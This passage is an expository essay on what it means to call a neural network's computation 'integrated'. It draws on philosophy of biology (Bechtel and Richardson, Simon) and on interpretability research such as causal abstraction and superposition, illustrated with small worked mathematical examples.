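# When a neural network is called integrated: a claim about the network or about the methods used on it

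## What does it mean to call a neural network's computation integrated?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, chooses these numbers by starting from random values and gradually adjusting them until the network does well on examples. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computation the trained network performs. They usually hope to split that computation into parts with distinct jobs, but they often fail, and some then conclude that the computation is "integrated".

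Calling a neural network's computation integrated can mean that the network has no separable parts, or that researchers have not found any with the tools tried so far. Philosophers of biology used the word "integrated" before interpretability research existed, and in more than one sense.

### What a network consists of

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron, which only loosely resembles a biological neuron. It receives some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron might have the weights 2 and −1. If it receives 3 and 4, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the output is 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2 and the output is 0. The output is called the neuron's *activation*. Weights normally stay the same after training, while activations change with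 every input.

Each layer of neurons in a neural network takes the previous layer's activations as its input. A large language model has dozens of layers with thousands of neurons in each, so one neuron can affect a later one by many routes. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Some researchers look for meaningful directions in this space instead of meaningful neurons.

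Most language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads. A transformer splits text into a sequence of words and word fragments, and keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the sequence. Neurons combine numbers only within a position, while attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents. In a sentence that begins "Anna thanked Tom because she", a head might bring information about "Anna" to the position of "she".

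An interpretability researcher can read and overwrite any weight or activation in a neural network, but the network's file doesn't indicate which neurons or attention heads belong together or what they contribute. To find out, she records activations over many inputs to see what a component responds to, or switches a component off (called ablation) to see what the network can no longer do.

Physiologists did much the same to animals in the nineteenth century, and the method can mislead in a well-known way. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) retells an example from the psychologist R. L. Gregory, in which a radio hums when someone removes a certain resistor. A careless investigator might conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress humming, but the experiment only shows what the rest of the radio does without it. To learn what the resistor contributes when it is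 in place, the investigator needs an account of how the components normally work together.

### Decomposition and localization

*Discovering Complexity*, reissued in 2010 with a new introduction, studies how biologists and psychologists arrive at mechanistic explanations, which explain what a system does by what its parts do and how they interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes the book as the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", the school of philosophers who put such explanations at the centre of the life sciences.

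*Decomposition* divides a system into parts, or its activity into sub-tasks, so that what they do together explains the whole. *Localization* assigns a particular sub-task to a particular part. An early experiment on neural networks shows both. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) describes a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built from three small networks and a fourth, the gating network, which determined which of the three responded to a given input. The task was to report either where a letter appeared or which letter it was. During training, one network came to handle location and another came to handle identity, though nobody had assigned them these sub-tasks in advance. The identity network had neurons between its input and output, while the location network had none. Dividing the task into "where" and "which" is a decomposition, and matching each half to its own network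 is a localization.

The example is an easy one because the designers had already separated the three networks. Most networks have no such separation, but Bechtel and Richardson explicitly allow a functional unit to be scattered through the system. They ask for evidence that *something* performs each function in the decomposition, and they accept indirect evidence. For instance, an experimenter may be able to inhibit one function selectively without being able to identify the tissue responsible. A neural network whose sub-tasks each involve thousands of scattered neurons could therefore still count as decomposable in their sense.

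Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposability as a fallible assumption that investigators make, rather than a fact about nature. An investigator who starts to decompose a system supposes that a small number of functions produce its behaviour and that these functions interact very little, perhaps only additively. How realistic this is "can be decided only a posteriori", by checking how closely a model built on the assumption matches the system's actual behaviour. They call decomposition a heuristic, a rule of thumb that makes a search manageable by leaving out most of the possibilities. Heuristics fail systematically. BACON, a program that searches data for numerical laws, can find only laws of the mathematical forms its designers provided for, and decomposition likewise fails in just those systems that break its assumptions.

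Researchers make the assumption anyway because a system is much harder to describe without it. Bechtel and Richardson take an illustration from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose that a population varies at ten places in its genome, with two variants at each. If the variants pass to offspring independently, ten numbers describe the state of the population, one frequency for each place. If they don't, the geneticist has to track every combination of variants, which takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers. Interaction among the parts makes the description grow exponentially, and people are poor at reasoning about more than a few interacting variables. The appeal of decomposition therefore depends at least as much on the investigator as on the system.

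### From one component to an integrated system

According to Bechtel and Richardson, research on a mechanism tends to follow a certain path, which Bechtel illustrated in 1997 with the study of the brain.

It usually begins with *direct localization*, in which investigators attribute the whole activity to a single component. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area in the frontal cortex, based on evidence from patients with damage there. Because such a proposal is simple, new evidence can quickly show where it falls short.

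The typical repair is *complex localization*, which divides the activity among several components. Carl Wernicke did this for language in 1874, when he distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different brain areas. Models at this stage are linear, with each component performing its task and passing the result to the next.

When investigators then discover that later components also act on earlier ones, their model becomes one of an *integrated system*. Bechtel's example is the map of the macaque's visual system that Felleman and van Essen published in 1991. It has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of the 992 possible one-way connections (32 × 31). The great majority are paired with a connection running the other way. Despite this dense wiring, some regions deal with colour and others with shape or movement, as recordings from single cells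 had indicated.

The visual system is thus both integrated and made up of parts with distinct jobs. Bechtel's condition for this is that the components have "first-order independence", meaning that one can state what each component does, although other components modulate how it does it. He calls this weak modularity, in contrast to the stricter modules of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which work in near-isolation from one another.

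In this account, feedback marks an integrated system, so the word doesn't easily fit a language model. While a standard transformer computes its next word, information moves only from the first layer to the last. Later layers affect earlier ones only through the text, when the model reads its own output to produce the following word. Anyone who calls the computation of a single word integrated must therefore mean something other than feedback.

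### A word with more than one meaning

Bechtel and Richardson's 1993 book gives a definition that does not depend on feedback and is stronger than the 1997 one. It sorts systems by how far the organization of the whole determines what the parts do. In *aggregative* systems, at one end, organization hardly matters and the whole is close to a sum of its parts. A moving herd is nearly like this. In a *component system*, the organization matters for the whole, but each part still behaves according to its own nature and could be studied by itself. In an *integrated system*, the organization helps to determine the function of each part, so a part that is removed no longer does what it did. Bechtel and Richardson call such systems "minimally decomposable".

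Their example is the mitochondrion, which supplies an animal cell with most of its usable energy. Its ancestors were free-living organisms, but it is now so bound up with the cell's metabolism that nobody can understand how it works without taking the cell into account. They also quote the ecologist Richard Levins on systems whose subsystems evolved together and "are not even obviously separable", which makes it hard to decide what the relevant subsystems are.

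Levins's remark goes well beyond the description of the visual areas. Anatomists could list those areas, and the open question was how they influenced one another, whereas in Levins's case the list of parts is itself in doubt. The two descriptions overlap in intermediate cases, where a part has a job that can be stated but depends on its surroundings to do it. Still, a reader who takes "integrated" from one text and gives it the sense it has in the other will misunderstand the claim.

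The book's example falls somewhere between. Its seventh chapter, "Integrated Mechanisms", follows the study of alcoholic fermentation. The section headings, which the bookseller AbeBooks reprints, trace the path already described: a direct localization in a single agent called zymase, then a complex linear model, then an integrated system. Bechtel explains in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists draw fermentation as a stream from glucose to alcohol, with certain reactions off to the side, such as the reduction of the carrier molecule NAD+. These side reactions run in cycles that link separate steps of the main stream. Biochemists discovered this integration by identifying more of the reactions and connecting them, rather than by failing to find the steps.

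The book covers networks without modules two chapters later, under another name. Chapter 9, "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks", opens with a section on "Dispensing with Modules", discusses parallel distributed processing (the neural-network research of the 1980s) and gene regulation, and closes with "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". The book thus separates networks whose parts can't be assigned sub-tasks from the integrated mechanisms of chapter 7. An interpretability researcher who calls a model integrated because it seems to have no parts with distinct jobs is applying the title of chapter 7 to the subject of chapter 9.

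### Near-decomposability

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who in 1962 gave a more exact account of what it means for a system to have parts. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its interactions are strong within parts and weak, but not absent, between them. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, quotes the two propositions that define this property. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only "in an aggregate way", through something like their average state.

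Simon's illustration was a building with imperfectly insulated rooms, and the table shows a small version with invented numbers. Suppose that a house has two flats, A and B, with two rooms each, and that no heat escapes to the outside. Each entry gives the rate at which heat passes between two rooms, per hour and per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
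| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **B1** | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | – |

Each room's temperature changes at a rate found by multiplying its temperature difference from each of the other three rooms by the table entry for that pair, then adding the three results. The difference between the two rooms of a flat shrinks at a rate of 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.02 = 2.04 per hour, and the difference between the average temperatures of the flats at only 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 per hour. If the rooms start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, then after two hours the rooms within each flat are less than 0.2 degrees apart, while the flats' averages still differ by 17 degrees, down from 20. The gap between the flats takes about 37 hours to fall to one degree.

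A modeller who left out the weak links would predict that flat A settles at 25 degrees and flat B at 5, and that both stay there. After two hours this prediction is wrong by 1.5 degrees for each flat, which may be good enough. After 37 hours it is wrong by 9.5 degrees. Whether the house "has two parts" therefore depends partly on the period of time and on how much error one will accept.

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed measuring how integrated a system is by comparing the size of the interactions within subsystems with the size of those between them. Bechtel and Richardson read such a measure as an estimate of how far off a decomposed model's predictions will be. In the table, the entries within flats add up to 4 and those between flats to 0.16, a ratio of 25. If a modeller without a floor plan wrongly pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, the entries within her "parts" add up to 0.08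 and those between them to 4.08, so the ratio drops to about 0.02 even though the house is the same. If every entry were 1, each of the three ways of pairing the rooms would give a ratio of 0.5, so having the floor plan would not help.

The difficulty is greater for a neural network because someone has to decide what the rows and columns represent, whether neurons, heads, directions or something else, and how to measure the influence of one on another. A low ratio could therefore mean that the network has no parts or that the modeller has grouped the wrong things.

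Simon also gave a reason to expect near-decomposability in nature. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of about a thousand pieces. At each step, there is a one in a hundred chance that an interruption makes the unfinished work fall apart. The first watchmaker must fit all the pieces before anything holds together, and completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The second builds stable assemblies of ten pieces and then combines them, and each attempt at an assembly succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). If evolution works under similar conditions, most existing complex systems should be made of stable subsystems. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, answer the objection that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. They take the argument to be about stability more generally, because damaging, repairing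 or regulating a nearly independent part need not upset the rest.

It is unclear how much of this applies to artificial networks. Training typically adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling a network from finished pieces, and an interruption loses little progress because engineers save copies along the way. Even for organisms, the argument covers less than it seems to. Bechtel and Richardson cite Levins and Wimsatt for the point that subsystems, once joined, specialize and adapt to one another, which makes the whole less decomposable over time. Bechtel and Richardson leave open whether complex natural systems are decomposable in general.

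A part can also have its own job without being nearly independent of the others. Bechtel, in the later chapter on the brain, notes that brain regions send about as many connections backwards through the supposed stages of processing as forwards, with still more running sideways. He concludes that the regions perform specialized operations but are a good deal less independent than Simon's subsystems.

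### Two readings of the verdict

Researchers have claimed before that an organ has no specialized parts. In the 1820s the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of pigeons' brains. He found different functions for the brain stem, the cerebellum and the cerebrum, but no special regions within the cerebrum for perception, memory or problem solving. The deficits seemed to grow with the amount of tissue he removed, and he concluded that the cerebrum works as a whole. As Bechtel recounts, Broca and others later in the century did find specialized regions in the cortex. In 1950 Karl Lashley defended a more modest version of the claim. He accepted that basic sensation and movement had localized areas, but held that the rest of the cortex worked as a whole, especially for memory. That version lost support once physiologists could record from single neurons and found areas that respond to motion,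 colour, shape and the identity of objects.

In both cases, a finer instrument detected a specialization that a cruder one had missed. Two cases do not show that every finding of integration will be revised in this way, and the cortex did not turn out to be a set of isolated modules.

Bechtel and Richardson distinguish two mistakes investigators can make in such cases. In a *false localization*, the system does have parts with their own functions, but the investigators have named the wrong ones or looked at the wrong level. In the more radical case, the system is hardly decomposable or not decomposable at all, and the search for parts was a mistake from the beginning. Investigators whose research programme has failed may not be able to tell which mistake they made. Simon wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".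 If he was right, people would be bad at recognizing such a system even while studying one.

Every reading of "integrated" is compatible with a network being made of neurons and weights. The dispute is about structure between that level and the whole network. Povich and Craver point out that regular networks of simple nodes can be mechanisms without any nearly decomposable structure between the single node and the behaviour of the whole. Some philosophers argue that strong interaction alone rules out separable parts, and *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* makes a similar argument about living systems.

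Calling a network's computation integrated can mean that it has no separable parts (the *ontological reading*), or only that the methods tried did not find any (the *method-limit reading*). In 1997, Bechtel calls a system integrated when its components have statable jobs and influence one another heavily. This usage fits neither reading, because it is a claim about the system, and an investigator can make it only after finding the components. The 1993 definition is closer to the ontological reading, because it says that the organization of the whole determines what each part does. But it still differs from that reading, since a minimally decomposable system has constituents with functions.

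## What would have to be true for a network to have no separable parts?

On the ontological reading, an integrated computation has no separable parts. This is a universal negative: a single successful division into parts refutes it, while confirming it means ruling out every possible division. Written out in full, it becomes:

> The network cannot be divided into two or more admissible parts whose interaction stays below a stated bound β and which together reproduce the network's computation to within a tolerance ε over a stated range of inputs.

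No one can assess this sentence until four things are specified: which kinds of part are allowed, the tolerance, the range of inputs and the bound on interaction. Changing any one of them can make a true claim false.

### The four settings

A small function shows how three of the settings work. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes x + y + 0.1xy. Suppose also that an admissible division has one part that receives only x and another that receives only y, and adds their outputs. Such a division can't reproduce the function exactly, because neither part can compute the product 0.1xy alone.

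Whether the network has separable parts depends on the range of inputs and the tolerance. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the sum of the parts 1.05x − 0.025 and 1.05y is within 0.025 of the right answer. If x and y lie between 0 and 10, even the best pair of parts is sometimes wrong by 2.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the network therefore has separable parts on the narrow range but not on the wide one.

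Instead of approximating the product, we can let the two parts interact. If the first part adjusts the second, so that each unit of x makes y count for 10 per cent more, the two parts reproduce the function exactly for all inputs. They are still separable only if the bound on interaction permits a coupling this strong. Bechtel's weak modularity would permit it, because each part has a job we can state and the other part only modulates that job.

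Formal definitions from interpretability research have similar settings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation's faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, on which its intermediate values must closely match the network's activations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adds a tolerance ε and lets the user choose how to measure error. One user might measure it on naturally occurring inputs, and another on activations that an experimenter has altered. The second test is often harder to pass, since the altered activations may never occur without intervention.

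Gauderis and colleagues apply the tolerance to each part separately. If every part is exact, the whole is exact too, but small errors can grow as they pass through later parts. If 30 later parts each enlarge an error of 0.01 by 20 per cent, it ends up at about 2.4 (0.01 × 1.2³⁰). A researcher who states a tolerance therefore has to say whether it applies to the parts or to the final output.

The remaining setting is which kinds of parts are allowed. A strict choice is to allow only groups of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an *alignment* this way, if we take neurons as the network's variables. An alignment sorts these variables into non-overlapping blocks, one for each variable of a simpler model meant to explain the network, plus one for leftovers. A separate rule for each block translates its activations into a value of the corresponding variable.

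If the parts are groups of neurons, a computer could check whether a very small network has any separable parts by trying every way to divide it into two groups. There are 32,767 ways to divide 16 neurons, but more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000. Even a complete check would cover only groups of neurons, which may be the wrong parts to look for.

### A dense matrix with two independent parts

Consider a layer with two inputs and two neurons that only add up their weighted inputs. Its weights form the matrix

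W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

so its outputs are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. Each output depends on both inputs, and the cross-connections are half as strong as the direct ones. A researcher who admits only single neurons as parts, and requires cross-connections to be less than a tenth as strong as direct ones, would be right to say that this layer has no separable parts.

We can also describe the inputs by their sum and their difference. The sum of the outputs is 3(x₁ + x₂) and their difference is x₁ − x₂, so the layer triples the sum and preserves the difference, and neither affects the other. For example, the input (5, 1) gives the output (11, 7). The sum goes from 6 to 18, while the difference stays at 4. Geometrically, the layer stretches inputs by a factor of 3 along the direction (1, 1) and leaves them unchanged along (1, −1). If directions count as parts, this layer has two parts that don't interact.

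As in the example, every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions and a set of perpendicular output directions such that each input direction affects at most one output direction, and no two affect the same one. This is called the singular value decomposition. A network made only of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, however many layers it has. So if directions are admissible as parts, the ontological reading is false of every purely linear network whose output can vary in more than one direction.

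The answer can change again if the input and output directions have to be the same, as they do when a network applies one matrix repeatedly. For example, a matrix that rotates the plane by a quarter turn changes every direction, so it can't be separated into parts that each act along a fixed direction. But it has two separable parts if we allow curved coordinates, such as a point's distance from the centre and its angle. The rotation leaves the distance unchanged and adds 90 degrees to the angle, and neither result depends on the other coordinate.

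### Why ReLU limits the choice of directions

In most networks, neurons also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If we add ReLU to the layer above, the input (5, 1) still gives (11, 7), and the sum and difference are still independent. But the matrix leaves the input (3, −3), whose sum is 0, unchanged, and ReLU then turns it into (3, 0), whose sum is 3. The output's sum now depends on the input's difference, so the two directions interact, even though the weights are the same as before.

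This happens because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, while the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) each involve both neurons. The only invertible linear changes of coordinates that avoid this problem for all inputs are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. A researcher who describes a ReLU layer using other directions usually has to accept some interaction between them. Transformers allow more freedom in choosing directions for the activations passed from layer to layer, because those activations do not themselves go through a ReLU.

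Whether a network is separable also depends on the range of inputs. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, a ReLU network computes a linear function, which splits into independent directions as before. Almost any ReLU network is therefore separable into directions on a narrow enough range of inputs. A different set of active neurons gives a different linear function, usually with different directions, and ten neurons allow up to 1,024 such sets. The claim that a network isn't separable is informative only when the range of inputs covers many of these sets.

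### When anything counts as a part

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing every transformation of the activations is too permissive a response to the concern that neurons, and perhaps directions, are too narrow a class.

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. One task used to study it involves four items. The network must decide whether the statements "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" have the same truth value. One candidate algorithm evaluates each statement separately, stores the results in two variables, and compares them. If the network implements this algorithm, it should have a part for each variable.

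To test this, the experimenter needs an *alignment map*, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing information. She assigns some of the new coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables. Then she runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. In practice, she trains the alignment map to maximize this agreement.

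Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
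- The network already solves the task.

The proof relies on real numbers having unlimited decimal places, which lets a single coordinate hold a code for the entire input. The map in the proof gives every coordinate such a code. Each supposed part then contains enough information to work out any variable of any algorithm. A swap creates a combination of codes that does not normally occur, and the map can convert it into whatever activations make the network give the required answer. The map in effect stores the required answers, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

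Their summary is that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Because of the last assumption, the theorem covers only networks that already give the right answers and algorithms that give the same answers. The experiments also include networks that cannot do the task.

For the equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons and compared three kinds of alignment map. The first left the neurons as they were, the second could rotate or reflect the space of activations, and the third was a non-linear neural network. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm described above was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the two variables are easier to find early in the network. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on an untrained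 network with random weights.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on sentences like "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned this task, but the non-linear map was perfectly accurate on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, whereas an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's own performance more closely.

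The maps did not always succeed. When the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, the map failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where rotations also did reasonably well. Requiring a map to work on new names thus removed the spurious result in this case. Across five separately trained versions of this model, no alignment worked for one version that had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to poor training of the map.

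Another failure shows that researchers may be unable to find a perfect map even when one exists. A different algorithm for the equality task copies the first item into a variable, and it stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map could fit more than 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but no more than about 55 per cent of 1.28 million. It probably had too little capacity for the complicated function that the proof requires.

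For the ontological reading, the theorem matters more than these failures. If every lossless transformation is admissible, the reading is false of every network that meets the five assumptions, whatever its inner workings. The claim therefore has content only if some lossless transformations are inadmissible.

### Where to draw the line

Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about how networks encode information, and each suggests a class of admissible parts. Information might be in groups of neurons, in directions and the flat spaces they span, or in curved shapes that only a non-linear map can separate. If researchers knew which hypothesis was true, they would know which class to use, but one of their main ways of finding out is to look for parts, which requires choosing a class first.

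Much current work allows directions as parts, and there is some support for this choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues cite work on language models as evidence of non-linear encoding, including a finding that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about words. No single direction captures a circle, but the plane that contains it is a flat, two-dimensional space, and a researcher can allow the whole plane as one part.

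Even if only directions count as parts, some of those parts can be spurious. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example about verb agreement. One direction in the activations carries the subject's grammatical number and so controls whether the verb is plural. The network also has a neuron that affects nothing. Suppose this neuron records the subject's gender. A direction at 45 degrees to both then contains some information about each. If an experimenter swaps the activation along this diagonal direction between two sentences that differ only in gender, she also shifts the activation along the number direction, which can change the verb. She might wrongly conclude that the network uses gender to choose the verb.

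Gauderis and colleagues suggest penalizing complicated parts rather than forbidding them. They add the length of each part's description to the length of a description of how the parts connect, and prefer divisions with a shorter total. This would heavily penalize the answer book in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because its description would have to include every arbitrary entry.

But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Gauderis and colleagues let researchers choose a language that gives short descriptions to the structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Researchers then choose a language instead of a class of parts, and a network might have a division with a short description in one language but none in another.

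### Computations that resist division

Even with a fixed class of parts, it is hard to find a computation that clearly has none. A natural candidate is XOR, which takes two bits, x and y (each 0 or 1), and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If XOR were the sum of a part g that depends only on x and a part h that depends only on y, then XOR(0,0) + XOR(1,1) would equal XOR(0,1) + XOR(1,0), because both would add up to g(0) + g(1) + h(0) + h(1). But the first sum is 0 and the second is 2. At best, g and h can spread this discrepancy evenly over the four inputs by adding up to ½ on each, which is an error of ½ every time.

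A network can nevertheless compute XOR with two ReLU neurons:

XOR(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1).

The first neuron counts the ones, and the second detects when there are two. Each has a role we can describe, though that role involves both x and y. The computation of XOR can be divided into steps, even though XOR can't be written as a function of x plus a function of y.

The contrast is greater for parity, which extends XOR to many bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows all the bits except one can only guess the parity, because the last bit might reverse it. Adding up parts that each ignore at least one bit therefore does no better than answering ½ every time. Yet parity is easy to compute by taking the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result with the third bit, and so on. For 20 bits this takes 19 identical steps, each passing a single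 bit to the next. The bits can be taken in any order, so there are many equally short chains, and researchers who find different ones may disagree.

A short chain can compute parity, but a particular network might get the same answers in some other way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match how the network produces them. The ontological reading is about the computation inside a given network, so only a division that matches that computation refutes it.

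Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Danhofer and colleagues that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. For a neural network, one such breakdown is its own arithmetic, a long series of additions and multiplications. If steps this small count as parts, every network has separable parts. Anyone defending the ontological reading must therefore require parts to be larger and fewer than these elementary operations.

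### Functions with no short circuit

Some functions can't be divided into a small number of steps, as Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s with a counting argument. A function of 20 bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs and can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ such functions. In a circuit of 30,000 gates that each combine two bits, 4 bits can specify what a gate does, and 15 bits can specify where each of its two inputs comes from. That is 34 bits per gate and 1,020,000 bits for the circuit, so circuits of this size can compute at most 2¹⁰²⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, which is less than one in 2²⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the total. A function picked at random therefore almost certainly needs more than 30,000 gates, while parity needs 19.

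Even so, a random function has separable parts of a kind. We can write it as a table with 1,048,576 rows, one for each input, where no row affects another. This division is useless as an explanation, but it meets the definition unless we limit the number of admissible parts. Having no short description is therefore different from having no separable parts. The function x + y + 100xy also shows this difference, since its description is very short but its two inputs interact strongly.

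A trained network is also unlikely to compute anything like a random function. A table for a random function of 1,000 bits would have about 10³⁰¹ rows, more than any computer could store. A network that accepts inputs of this length has far fewer weights than that, so the network is itself a comparatively short circuit for the function it computes, and few functions have one. We don't know whether the function also has a description much shorter than the network.

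Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect a compact division in many networks. They equate structure with compressibility, and argue that a network can generalize only by learning regularities in its training data. A network trained on randomized data may memorize it, but has no regularities to learn. If so, a network that has memorized random answers is a better candidate for lacking a compact division than one that does well on new examples. But the argument supports only the existence of a shorter description, which may not divide the network into parts with distinct functions.

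Proving that a particular function has no small circuit is much harder than showing that most functions have none. For functions of four or five bits, a computer can search through the possible circuits. For large functions whose answers are easy to check, the best proven results rule out only circuits with fewer than a few gates per input bit. Mathematicians therefore do not know how to prove that a large network's function has no short division into steps when there is no restriction on what the steps may be.

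### How separable a network is

Once the class of parts and the range of inputs are fixed, the other two settings usually make separability a matter of degree. In the earlier example, x + y + cxy with x and y between 0 and 1, the best sum of a part for x and a part for y is wrong by at most a quarter of the size of c. When c is 0, the parts are completely separable. When c is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.025, and when c is −2, which gives XOR on bits, it is 0.5. The error grows in proportion to the size of c, without a jump, so a line between separable and inseparable has to come from the purpose of the explanation.

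For a real network, we could find the smallest interaction between parts among all admissible divisions whose error is within a given tolerance. Plotting this minimum against the tolerance would give a curve, which can fall because a larger tolerance may admit a division with less interaction. Simon's near-decomposable systems would have very low curves. If the curve stayed high even at large tolerances, that would be as close as a measurement could come to supporting the ontological reading.

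A curve of this kind still depends on which class of parts is allowed. For the matrix W, the curve is high if only neurons count as parts and zero if directions do. One researcher could therefore report that a network is integrated and another that the same network has independent parts, and both could be right.

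## What does a failed decomposition say about the tools that were used?

On the method-limit reading, what we can infer about a network from a verdict that it is integrated depends on how easily the researchers' methods could have missed its parts. The researchers may have divided the network into the wrong units, or assumed that its parts have a simpler geometry than they do. Their search may have stopped at a poor solution when a better one existed. They may have used too little data, or data that never activated the relevant parts. Or they may have tried to explain a behaviour that the network doesn't really have.

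Researchers ran into the problem of units early, and their picture of what networks contain changed considerably when they switched to a different kind of unit.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious way to divide a network is by neuron. Some neurons have a clear function, such as the neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*, and most neurons in large language models seem to be of this kind. Dividing the network into larger units doesn't solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that some of what a language model represents may be spread over several layers.

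If only neurons, heads and layers count as parts, these findings support calling the network integrated. But they could also result from superposition, in which a network represents many properties of its input separately, called *features*, while using the same neurons for several of them.

In the smallest example, a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number. Each feature is usually absent (0), and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If x₂ is 0.6 and x₁ is absent, h is −0.6 and the network correctly recovers 0 and 0.6. But if both are present at these strengths, h is 0.2 and the network recovers 0.2 and 0, which is wrong for both.

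Whether sharing reduces the error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and that when it is present, all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A network that stores only x₁, and always outputs the average for x₂, has a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores both has an error of p²/3, which is lower when p is below 4/7. For example, if each feature is present a tenth of the time, the error is 0.003 for storing both and 0.031 for storing one. If the features are always present, the errors are 0.333 and 0.083.

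Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a general version of this task. The input is a list x of n features, each of which is 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, so the experimenters could see which features it had stored and which overlapped.

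With five features and m = 2, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When all features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, arranged in two opposite pairs as in the example above. At 90 per cent it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot remove the interference between overlapping features. ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative b can also remove small positive interference.

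The pentagon looks integrated to anyone who studies the two stored numbers one at a time. If the first feature lies along the first number's axis, the five features change that number by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. Yet each feature has its own direction, and the network can usually recover the feature. The separation is approximate, since each feature also registers at about a third of its strength in its two neighbours' directions, and it fails on inputs where many features occur together.

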